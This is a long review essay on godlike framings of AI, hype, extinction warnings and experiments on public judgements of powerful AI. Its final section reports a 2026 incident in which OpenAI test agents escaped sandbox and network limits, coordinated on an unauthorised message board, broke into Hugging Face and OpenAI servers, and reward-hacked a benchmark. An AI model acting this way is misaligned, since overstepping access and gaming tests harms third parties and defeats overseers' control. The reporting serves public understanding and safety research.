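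Other borrowings come from prophecy. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci, whom Musa Giuliano cites, found the categories of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books about AI and robotics. Critics call the hope of escaping the body and living for ever in a transformed world "the rapture of the geeks". Lindsay finds the same prophecy in current talk of AGI, and he accuses the people who make it of contradicting themselves. For example, a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie describes AI both as a source of world order and as a destabilizing force. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, and Lindsay thinks this helps explain why people can claim anything about AGI. However, the two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, since one technology can do both, as gunpowder did when it helped kings impose order at home and made wars between them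 more destructive.

In *AI and the Metaphor of the Divine*, Bylieva and Nordmann (2023) examine four aspects of the comparison between AI and God: creation, omniscience, mystery and theodicy (the attempt to explain why a good and all-powerful God permits evil). On creation, they observe that human makers most resemble God when their creation rebels.

Some writers who describe AI as godlike compare surveillance to omniscience. Cameras, phones and databases record much of what people do, the records are hard to erase, and AI can analyse them in real time. The comparison fits the feeling of being watched, but it fits much less well as a description of knowledge. For example, a shop's database may record that a woman bought a tent, but not whether she is going camping or has lost her home.

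AI seems mysterious because people cannot follow how a neural network reaches its answers. If they also believe that machines don't make mistakes, they have little choice but to trust those answers. Bylieva and Nordmann think this helps to explain the success of AI matchmaking. Nobody has a scientific theory of love to check the machine's suggestion against, so the suggestion can feel like fate. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied related language in social media posts whose writers say they have been "blessed by the algorithm", a phrase that treats a program's output as a favour from above. But these writers may not mean it religiously, just as many people who say "thank God" are not praying.

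Bylieva and Nordmann describe a new theodicy in which people imagine an all-knowing, all-powerful machine and then try to add goodness to the design, whereas the old theodicy took God's goodness as given. The machine is supposed to reduce evil by predicting floods and epidemics and by replacing ignorant or selfish human decision-makers. But people disagree about morality, so they could rely on the machine's moral judgement only if they accepted that it knew better than they did. Even then, it might not act on what it knew. Bylieva and Nordmann see in this a desire "to be relieved of responsibility for technological progress". They point out that most unethical behaviour by AI today results from human decisions, such as the choice of biased training data.

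Their claim about desire is a conjecture, because they interviewed nobody. A bank that lets software approve loans may simply want to pay fewer clerks. They also suggest a better comparison, in which AI is an alien intelligence that far exceeds human powers in some respects, works quite differently, and does not know everything. People who think of AI this way could still consider it dangerous without revering it.

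Neither paper can show how common godlike descriptions are. Musa Giuliano chose his examples by hand, which is reasonable in an essay, but he concludes that myth, fiction and religion are closely connected to the ideas of "a significant percentage, if not a majority" of AI practitioners. A few dozen quotations cannot establish that, and he also warns against treating AI researchers as a single group. Some of the work he cites is more systematic, though it concerns robots and spaceships more than gods. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed thirty years of coverage in the *New York Times* and found that AI became more strongly associated with science fiction in the early 1990s. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, science fiction came up in nearly every conversation, though few researchers thought their work might come directly from it.

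Science can also influence myth. According to the psychologist Brian Lancaster, the early Golem stories had no disobedient servant and no danger to human life. Storytellers added both later, as attitudes to science changed. If he is right, the Golem is poor evidence that modern worries about AI come from an ancient fear, because such worries had already changed the story.

### A promise nobody can check yet

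Belsunces Gonçalves examines how this language is used, and applies the term "deep hype" to promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified date. Because nobody can test these promises in the present, they can attract money for a long time. Ordinary hype is about a product that soon either works or disappoints people.

Forecasts of AGI and superintelligence can be hard to refute. In September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". If that means two to five thousand, any date from early 2030 to 2038 would fit the forecast. Shane Legg of DeepMind was more precise in 2011, when he gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. But even this forecast is hard to refute on its own, because a 50 per cent chance is compatible with either outcome.

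The definition of AGI can change, as can the date it is expected to arrive. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to count AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. That threshold is measurable, but it has little to do with godlike power, since a company could earn that much from a very good AI office assistant.

Belsunces Gonçalves sorts the uncertainty around AGI into nine kinds, from what the term means to whether humanity will survive. The evidence is a selection of statements by prominent people, and the paper doesn't explain how they were chosen, except to note that ChatGPT helped find some of the sources. It also gets an important sequence wrong by placing an open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after a Senate hearing in May 2023. The letter had appeared in March. More seriously, the paper describes the feasibility of AGI as controversial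 but later says flatly that AGI "is not technically feasible". The argument about hype doesn't depend on that claim, because vague promises can keep investors interested whether or not the technology is possible.

The AI Now Institute argues that companies and their supporters cast AGI as "so all-powerful" that its future solutions justify whatever the industry spends or damages now. Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who doubts that people will coordinate well enough to solve climate change. He concludes that they should build more data centres, despite the emissions, because AI has a better chance of solving it. If AGI could solve any problem, almost any present expense or damage would look small beside the benefit. If the claim were about one specific solution, such as a cheaper battery, people could compare the savings with the emissions. The institute adds that, however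 capable AI becomes, building homes for climate refugees and getting governments to cooperate would still be political tasks.

Talk of an all-powerful technology also changes who counts as an expert. Nurses know things about patient care that programmers do not, and parents have views on facial recognition in their children's schools. If people expect AGI to transform every field, they may treat its developers as authorities on all of them and workers as passive recipients of the change.

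The United States government acted on similar promises in the 1980s, when it spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping for military uses of AI and worried about Japanese competition. The programme failed to meet its own goals. The AI Now Institute compares it to present AI companies because it also relied on scaling up computing power and data. The institute also cites a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is a reason for caution about one method, but it is more than a year and a half old, and the failure of a project forty years ago is weak evidence of what much larger computers can do.

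Large investments and promises of AGI do appear together. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round for any private technology start-up, with AGI research as a stated aim. Belsunces Gonçalves treats this as a product of deep hype. However, OpenAI had an extremely popular chatbot, and investors might have paid for that alone. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare companies with similar products but different promises.

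### From journals to parliaments

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, studied warnings of catastrophe more systematically. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases for papers on AI that used phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". The search produced 233 results. They kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each of these.

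Many of the papers define AI by its competition with humans, and a considerable share mention consciousness, sentience or similar qualities when they discuss a loss of control. Some show what Bareis and colleagues call an "almost messianic confidence" that machines will equal or surpass people. Almost none discuss the chips, money and institutions that AI needs, which supports Mueller's complaint, at least for this literature, that warnings leave out supply chains. One exception is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that resource shortages and the laws of physics will eventually limit improvements in AI.

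Bareis and colleagues also distrust calculated probabilities of disaster, which they think make speculation sound objective and its author seem like an expert. This can happen, but a number also makes its author easier to correct. Anyone can see that Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled between 2021 and May 2022 and ask him why, whereas a writer who says only that disaster "may" happen never has to revise that claim.

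The reviewers' search terms picked out papers about catastrophe, so the review cannot show how many AI researchers expect one. It describes tendencies with words such as "many", usually without counts. It also leaves out blogs and most books, although the reviewers accept that work outside peer-reviewed journals dominates the debate.

They argue that these ideas have reached governments. Their leading example is Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, who warned the European Parliament in September 2023 about the "risk of extinction from AI". She was repeating the words of the statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation, had published earlier that year and that Altman and Hassabis had signed. In October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who also warns of extinction, became chair of a working group on the Commission's code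 of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill that would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable for harm.

These examples come from the review's introduction, not its findings. They show that a campaign's wording reached a speech in parliament within months, but not that it changed any law. The governor of California rejected the bill. A stronger test would be to compare drafts of laws from before and after such warnings, and to ask the officials who wrote them what had changed their minds.

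Bareis and colleagues' least convincing claim is that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, both men oppose regulation of AI or are sceptical of it, and Andreessen has written that slowing AI down would cost lives and be a form of murder. Both may believe that AI will be enormously powerful, but they draw the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky, and grouping them with him overlooks their disagreement about what governments should do.

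### Do the warnings advertise the product?

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats sellers' claims about a technology but treats them as bad news. For example, if a company advertises software that can change anybody's vote, a critic who warns that the software will end democracy has accepted the company's claim. A critic who tested the software might find that it changes one vote in a thousand.

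The AI Now Institute says that warnings of extinction often portray AI systems as all-powerful when the real systems are flawed, and that they draw attention to the products they are meant to restrain. Such warnings also encourage the idea of an arms race, since a government that believes in a supremely dangerous technology will want to get it before its rivals do. Belsunces Gonçalves, and Bareis and colleagues, both borrow the historian David Brock's phrase for such fears, "wishful worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have".

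A company may benefit from warning that its AI is powerful enough to be deadly, because the warning also implies that the AI works, and customers may want a safer version of something so capable. Tobacco companies, by contrast, spent decades encouraging doubt about the harm that cigarettes do. A warning that an AI often gets simple facts wrong would be much worse for business. Lindsay adds that established companies could gain from the safety rules they ask for, because those rules would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete.

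But many people who warn about AI have no product to sell. Bareis and colleagues name Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, among the eminent scientists who make the strongest claims about the threats or promise of AI. Yudkowsky wants a ban on large training runs to be "indefinite and worldwide", which someone selling AI would be unlikely to request. Some warnings also predate any AI product a company could have been selling. Wiener published his argument about machines that follow instructions literally in 1964, and Good's warning followed a year later.

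People with no product to sell can still have interests, since institutes need donors and scholars need readers. But it is hard to infer a person's message from who funds them. Musa Giuliano identifies Thiel as a major donor to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Lindsay, by 2025 Thiel was naming Yudkowsky as a candidate for the Antichrist, arguing that fear of AGI could lead to a global tyranny.

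This reply works against an accusation of bad faith, but less well against the AI Now Institute's claim, which is mainly about effects. An investor might read a sincere warning by Bengio and decide to buy shares in an AI company. The institute offers no measure of how often this happens, and the same warning might persuade another investor to stay away. Researchers have tested whether talk of doom distracts people from present harms, which is a separate question from whether it helps sell AI.

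Criti-hype is therefore a fair description of critics who take a company's word for what its system can do, but not of those who reach a similar conclusion by their own argument. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, may be a bad argument, but it did not come from a company's marketing.

### The charge of idolatry

Religious critics object to godlike AI for a different reason. The Vatican's 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova* treats worshipping AI in place of God as idolatry, because AI is something people have made. This objection does not depend on what AI can do, so a believer could accept the argument that AI might gain near-unlimited power and still say that nobody should worship it.

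Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, is about AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the conditions of workers.

Pope Leo begins with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city in which God and humanity live together. Today's Catholic (2026) quotes his warning against a "Babel syndrome", which he defines as "the idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak". He also rejects the pretence that data can capture everything, including the mystery of a person. The idol in this passage is money, and people build the machine while serving it. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) also describes his Babel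 as an achievement that concentrates power and weakens truth.

Musa Giuliano uses the same story as an example of people whose attempt to obtain God's power ended badly. In both readings the builders are at fault, and the tower has no goals of its own. Vatican News' *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’* reports Leo's view that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. This view is close to Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to follow the humans. It is less applicable to Yudkowsky's fear of a machine with goals that none of those people wanted.

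### Motive, truth and belief

Even if everyone who called AI all-powerful stood to make money from it, that would not show that they were wrong. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The argument that leads from Good's ultraintelligent machine to a decisive strategic advantage has the same strengths and weaknesses whoever makes it. Its resemblance to religious ideas doesn't settle whether it is right either.

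Motives matter more when nobody can check a claim. If Hassabis gives an assurance about AGI without explaining it, his position at Google DeepMind is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing him. Once he has provided evidence, people can judge it instead of his motives.

Texts are also a poor guide to whether people see AI as all-powerful. Someone who reads about godlike AI may still correct a chatbot's mistakes, and someone who has never seen the phrase may do whatever the chatbot suggests. Researchers have to ask people what they believe or watch what they do.

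## Experiments and surveys on how people judge AI they think powerful

### Do people liken AI to gods?

*God-like robots* (Spatola and Urbanska, 2020) reports two studies in France on whether people mentally group machines with gods or with humans and animals. In one, 76 psychology students with an average age of 19 answered the same ten questions about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals, on a scale from 1 to 7. Six questions measured positive feelings, such as whether the student could trust the entity for protection and care, and four measured anger and disappointment.

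Spatola and Urbanska then ran a cluster analysis, which groups things whose scores rise and fall together. AI and robots formed a close pair within a group that also included gods, while humans and animals formed a separate group.

The link between students' feelings toward gods and toward machines came mostly from the negative questions. Anger and disappointment toward gods shared about 43 per cent of their variation with the same feelings toward machines, but positive feelings shared only about 7 per cent. Students who resented gods tended to resent AI as well, but trust in one only weakly predicted trust in the other. These correlations do not show that the students believed AI resembles a god. Spatola and Urbanska acknowledge that the questionnaire was designed for attitudes to God, which limited what it could detect. It also measures feelings, so it cannot show how much power the students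 thought AI had.

The other study measured reaction times. Forty-nine adults saw strings of letters on a screen and pressed a key to say whether each was a real French word. Twelve of the words were religious, such as "sanctuary", and twelve were neutral, such as "silhouette". Before each string, participants saw another word or phrase, the prime, for a quarter of a second. The prime referred to gods, to AI or robots, to humans or animals, or to nothing relevant. People usually recognise a word faster if they have just seen one with a related meaning.

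| Prime | Religious words (milliseconds) | Neutral words (milliseconds) | Advantage for religious words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gods | 603 | 662 | 59 |
| AI or robots | 593 | 652 | 59 |
| Humans or animals | 645 | 653 | 8 |
| Irrelevant phrase | 660 | 662 | 2 |

Mentioning AI sped up participants' responses to religious words exactly as much as mentioning gods did. This shows an association, which doesn't mean that participants believed AI was godlike. "Doctor" likewise makes people faster to recognise "nurse", though they don't think doctors are nurses. The participants may have linked robots with religion because of films in which machines judge or save humanity. Spatola and Urbanska also suggest that people might group gods and machines together as "not like me". The p-value printed for the main comparison, 0.044, is about ten times what the accompanying test statistic implies. Correcting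 this error would make the result stronger, but 49 people are still a small sample, and nobody knows whether the effect would be the same now that many people use AI every day.

Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, cite this work as evidence that people credit machines with nearly supernatural abilities. In their own small study, 76 business executives attended a day-long seminar on AI. Afterwards the executives were more inclined to believe that automation lets humans "break" laws of nature and gives them superhuman abilities, which are beliefs about the power of the people who use machines rather than of the machines themselves.

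Jackson and colleagues' main finding is that religiosity fell by about 3 per cent a decade in countries with many industrial robots and hardly changed in countries with few. They used surveys of more than two million people in 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, and the pattern remained when they allowed for national wealth, mobile phones and access to electricity. They think that people have less practical need of God when machines can solve their problems. If so, people may turn to AI for some of the help they once sought from God without coming to revere AI, just as a farmer may rely on a weather forecast instead of praying for rain without revering the forecast.

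Religious people don't seem to avoid AI, however. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports two preregistered studies of 695 Americans, in which more religious people were more open to asking AI for moral advice. This does not contradict Jackson and colleagues, who measured how religiosity changed over time, but it makes it harder to argue that AI and God compete for the same people.

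All these researchers chose the comparisons. For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues instead asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI. They collected more than 12,000 over twelve months, sorted them into twenty common types, and used language models to score how humanlike, warm and competent each made AI seem. Humanlikeness rose by 34 per cent over the year and warmth by 41 per cent. Asking for a metaphor avoids suggesting the idea of God to respondents, but none of the three scores measures power. "A brilliant assistant" would score well on competence even though an assistant takes orders.

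### Thinking of God and taking advice from AI

Uyar predicts that people will defer to a machine they think all-powerful. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, instead studied whether thinking about God affects deference to AI. They prompted some participants to think about God and then measured how willing they were to consider an AI's recommendations. In eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people, they reported that thinking about God made participants more willing to do so and less reliant on human advisers. The choices included food, mutual funds, dental procedures and, according to Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, romantic partners.

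Karataş and Cutright explain this by saying that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advice. They also tested whether people accept AI because it seems as mysterious as God, and found no support for that idea. So even if their results are sound, they give little support to Uyar's prediction. The participants would have turned to AI because their opinion of people had fallen, which doesn't require believing that the machine is godlike.

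These results may not be reliable. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments, closely following the original procedures, and found weaker effects. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research and catalogues replications, lists this one as failed. In four of the experiments, the correlation between thinking about God and relying on AI was 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. A correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in people's reliance on AI.

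Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they cannot say why the effect failed to appear. In *Reply to Moore et al* (2024), Karataş and Cutright suggest that the effect might have depended on how well participants followed the instructions meant to make them think about God, and on what they already thought of AI. Both explanations are reasonable. Participants who rushed through the exercise, for example, would not really have thought about God. But both explanations were proposed after the replication failed, so they need to be tested in a new experiment, with the predictions written down beforehand.

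Karataş and Cutright also have survey data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of robo-advisors, programs that give financial advice. These data are consistent with the experiments, but a survey cannot easily separate the effect of religion from the effects of other differences between countries and between investors.

People may not need to feel small to accept AI. *Feeling powerful and less emotional* found that making people feel powerful, through role-play and other exercises, made them less averse to medical AI. The paper's explanation is that powerful people rely less on emotion. Perhaps feeling small and feeling powerful can both make AI more acceptable, but for different reasons. In both lines of research, though, the experimenters changed how participants felt about themselves or other people and told them nothing about how powerful the AI was.

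Deference also depends on what the machine recommends. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people were more willing to act on an AI's moral verdict if it matched their existing beliefs, and if they viewed AI favourably in general. Uyar fears politicians who obey the machine, but a politician who mostly accepts the verdicts that suit him poses a different problem, because he is still using his own judgment and can cite the machine to support it.

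### What people think of AI that surpasses them

Myers and Everett (2026) come closest to testing Uyar's prediction in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, which examines whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. In three pilot studies, each with about 400 British recruits before exclusions, they varied how intelligent an AI sounded and asked people to rate it from 1 to 7.

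In one pilot, 331 people read a forecast attributed to experts. Half read that AI would probably become far more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and the other half read that it could never become smart in the way people are. In another pilot, 374 people read about an imaginary system called OmegaAI. In one version, it had found a promising vaccine within minutes, after scientists had spent years on the problem. In the other, it gave nonsensical answers and mentioned some proteins that did not exist.

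| Average rating | AI will never match humans | AI will surpass humans | OmegaAI fails | OmegaAI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4.21 | 6.13 | 3.60 | 5.42 |
| Morality | 2.57 | 3.20 | 2.72 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.26 | 3.80 | 3.10 | 4.63 |
| Danger | 4.05 | 5.08 | 4.39 | 4.07 |

The forecast of superhuman AI made people both more afraid and more trusting, so Uyar's prediction of surrender and Johnson and Verdicchio's prediction of fear were each partly right. Ratings of danger rose by about one point, while trust rose by about half a point but stayed below the middle of the scale.

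The vaccine story, by contrast, raised trust by a point and a half and slightly lowered ratings of danger, though the evidence for the drop in danger is weak. Both stories describe a highly intelligent machine, but in the forecast AI will surpass the readers, while in the vaccine story it has done something useful for them. A company that wants people to rely on its product would do better with the vaccine story. This comparison is tentative because the pilots were separate studies and their other versions also differed. One would also expect people to trust a system that finds vaccines more than one that invents proteins, so much of the rise in trust is simply good sense.

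Myers and Everett's participants expected the more intelligent AI to be somewhat more moral, but still less moral than an average human. Their morality ratings are relevant to Uyar's fear that people will let a brilliant machine decide moral questions. Their expectation also differs slightly from the orthogonality thesis, held by Bostrom and others, which says that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any aim.

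In the remaining pilot, 185 people rated the morality of an OmegaAI comparable to ChatGPT, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough had made it "super intelligent". Their average rating rose from 3.22 to 3.46. In a separate group, who read that it had become "super moral", the average rose from 3.18 to 5.08. People can evidently imagine a very moral machine, but hearing that a machine is very intelligent does not persuade many of them that it is also very moral.

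The participants in the pilots only answered questions, and none had to act on a machine's advice. A person may give an AI 3.80 for trustworthiness and then do what it says because checking would take an hour. The stories also vary the AI's intelligence rather than its power, and none of the three pilots presents a machine that controls a power station or resists being switched off. They don't isolate intelligence completely either, because the more intelligent AI also has a human-sounding capacity to reason and understand, so readers may be responding to a machine that seems more like a person.

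### Who gets the credit, and who gets the blame?

The same difficulty affects research on responsibility. Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, took their question from a portrait made with AI that the auction house Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018. Several people could claim credit for it, including the artists who selected and sold the picture and the programmers whose work they had used. Epstein and colleagues found that people who saw AI as more humanlike held the system more responsible and divided the credit differently among the humans.

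They then described the AI to some participants as a tool that an artist used, and to others as an agent that created the work. Participants who read the agent description assigned less of the responsibility to the artist and more to the technologists who had developed the system.

This partly supports the complaint that talk of machine agency excuses people, since the artist did the same things in both versions and only the wording differed. But the critics warn that responsibility will disappear into the machine, and here some of it moved to the people who built it. If blame worked the same way, a hospital that described its triage program as an independent decision-maker might look less guilty after a mistake, and the company that sold the program might look guiltier. The company would therefore have good reason to avoid such language.

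Blame may work differently, because a portrait harms nobody and people tend to ask harder questions about control after an injury than after a sale. The experiment also made the AI sound like an agent, but not an unstoppable one. A garden robot with a name and a friendly voice seems humanlike but has very little power, while a program that silently runs a national electricity grid has great power and may not seem humanlike.

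None of the experiments described here varies a machine's power separately from its humanlikeness and then measures whom people blame for a harm. Such an experiment would need four versions of the same accident, such as a program putting a patient too low on a waiting list. In two versions the program has a name and "decides", and in the other two it "produces a ranking". One version in each pair would say that the program already runs hospitals across the country and outperforms every human planner, and the other would say that it only ranks patients in this ward.

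In every story, the nurse on duty would also have to be able to overrule the program in thirty seconds. If participants read that nobody could overrule it, they would be right to blame the nurse less, so the experiment would not test the critics' claim that descriptions of great power reduce blame even for people who did have control. Such a study would not be difficult to run. Myers and Everett calculated that they needed 352 people to detect a fairly small difference between two groups, and a few times that number would probably be enough for four.

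Without it, the only evidence that talk of all-powerful AI excuses people is a plausible argument, some examples and an experiment about art.

### Do warnings of extinction distract the public?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim much more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States, for a total of 10,800.

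Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. Not every experiment included all three questions.

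For the most part, people who read warnings of extinction were no less concerned about present harms than the control group, which suggests that the warnings didn't distract them. The warnings raised the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They also slightly raised the belief that AI could cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically reliable. Reading that AI could destroy humanity may make it easier to believe that AI could also spread false news.

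One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and even if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance.

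The third experiment was larger and asked each participant about more outcomes. It found a rise of 0.11 points where the second had found a fall, but the rise was too small to distinguish from zero. Judging by the published p-value, the true effect is probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. Warnings may still have some effect, but a fall as large as 0.42 points is unlikely.

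Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because human extinction would seem to matter more than a biased hiring program. Perhaps they found extinction hard to take seriously, or perhaps a ten-point scale didn't let them rate it high enough to show the difference.

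A short experiment like this has limits. Participants read five headlines, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. A person can also give ten out of ten to extinction, biased software and lost jobs all at once, but newspapers have limited space, and time a legislature spends on superintelligence is not available for facial recognition. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. This claim is more cautious than the paper's title and closer to what the experiments found.

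These experiments also don't show how the people who allocate money and write laws respond. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI make documented harms less visible. The review treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. Both claims could be true, because the public might worry about biased software as much as ever while ministers hold summits about human extinction.

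Counting debates and grants before and after the warnings of 2023 would not show whether the warnings drew attention and money away from present harms, because AI became more capable and more widely used in the same period. Spending on research into present harms might have risen because there were more of them, but still have risen less than it would have without the warnings.

### A message that does not mobilise

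Warnings of extinction may not hold people's attention well enough to be a distraction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as much as researchers. They work for organisations including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say they aim to build public demand for rules on AI. They measured what might move people to act, which is useful for a campaign but differs from what people believe or think about. Their interest does not obviously bias this result, however. They take extinction seriously and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so one might expect them to hope the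 same message would work on others.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine losing a child, but nobody has personal experience of a machine taking over the world. They suggest that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss the subject.

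Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an awkward exception to the explanation from fear of death. One of their own examples of a film that mobilised the public, *The Day After* (1983), was about nuclear war and reminded millions of viewers that they could die. The researchers answer that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, but it makes familiarity the important factor, so fear of death explains less. It also suggests that warnings about AI might become more effective if AI caused a disaster that people could picture.

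A June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries found that only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and in various polls around 60 per cent said they were concerned about losing control of it. Yet people ranked AI well below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. People can agree with a pollster that AI might escape human control without thinking about it often. Online searches for "AI extinction" also stayed very low despite the famous open letters, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories about suicides linked to AI appeared in August 2025.

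If this is right, the critics have less reason to fear that talk of extinction will distract the public from present harms, and those who warn of extinction have reason to be disappointed. But attitudes to AI can change quickly, and the message test is now about a year old.

### A survey of "sociotechnical blindness"

Judging by its vocabulary, one survey seems to measure what Johnson and Verdicchio describe. For *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) surveyed 1,151 adults online and on paper between July and October 2024. They measured nine attitudes, including general anxiety about AI, fear that AI will revolt, and "sociotechnical blindness".

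Johnson and Verdicchio's term means overlooking the people behind a machine. Uğur and Dursun's questionnaire, however, includes the statement "People often overlook the societal consequences of AI", and anyone who agrees with it has noticed an oversight in others. A high score therefore indicates something closer to awareness than to blindness, so the average of 3.41 out of 5 is not evidence that the public ignores the people behind AI.

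In the survey, people who thought that others neglect AI's social consequences were also more anxious about AI in general, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation in this sample does not support the critics' suspicion that fear of machines makes people forget about society. The average score for fear of an AI revolt was 3.03, almost exactly the middle of the scale.

The survey cannot show whether one attitude causes the other or something else, such as a general tendency to worry, causes both. Uğur and Dursun recruited people through mailing lists, social media and public institutions, so the sample may not represent any country. Some of their statistics are also inconsistent. They report that ten factors together explain 51 per cent of the variation in anxiety. In a sample of this size, that implies a test statistic of about 120, but the paper gives 46. The simple correlations are safer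 to use than the more elaborate model.

Researchers would need to ask a different kind of question to measure blindness in Johnson and Verdicchio's sense. They could describe an incident such as Randal Quran Reid's arrest, ask people to explain in their own words how it happened, and count how many mention the officers who accepted the match. Half of the participants could first read an article about godlike AI. If that half mentioned the officers less often, the result would support the critics, who currently lack such evidence.

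## What happened when AI agents exceeded their authority, and who answered for it

In late 2025 Milton Mueller wrote that scheming and reward hacking had not appeared in AI products released to customers. Scheming is when a system secretly pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Reward hacking is when it earns a high score in a way they did not intend, as a pupil might by stealing the exam paper. If both happen only in laboratory tests, the public has less reason to fear AI.

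In 2026, however, AI agents broke into the systems of an American technology company, several other organisations and at least five Australian government websites. An AI agent is a program that carries out a long task by using other software. These incidents test Mueller's statement. They also show whom people blame when a machine causes harm, which the experiment about an AI-made portrait could not show.

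### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, to decide what safeguards they needed. It intended the agents to work alone and without the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took full control of one server and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents then gained administrator access to a group of research computers on OpenAI's own network.

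OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

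They did all this to pass a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from those 198, some of which were impossible. The agents soon found ways to get the right answers without doing the work, but they believed the scoring program would also check their methods. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions, which is also how Fortune (2026) described the motive in July. The attack was pointless in either case, because the scoring program did not check how the agents had found their answers.

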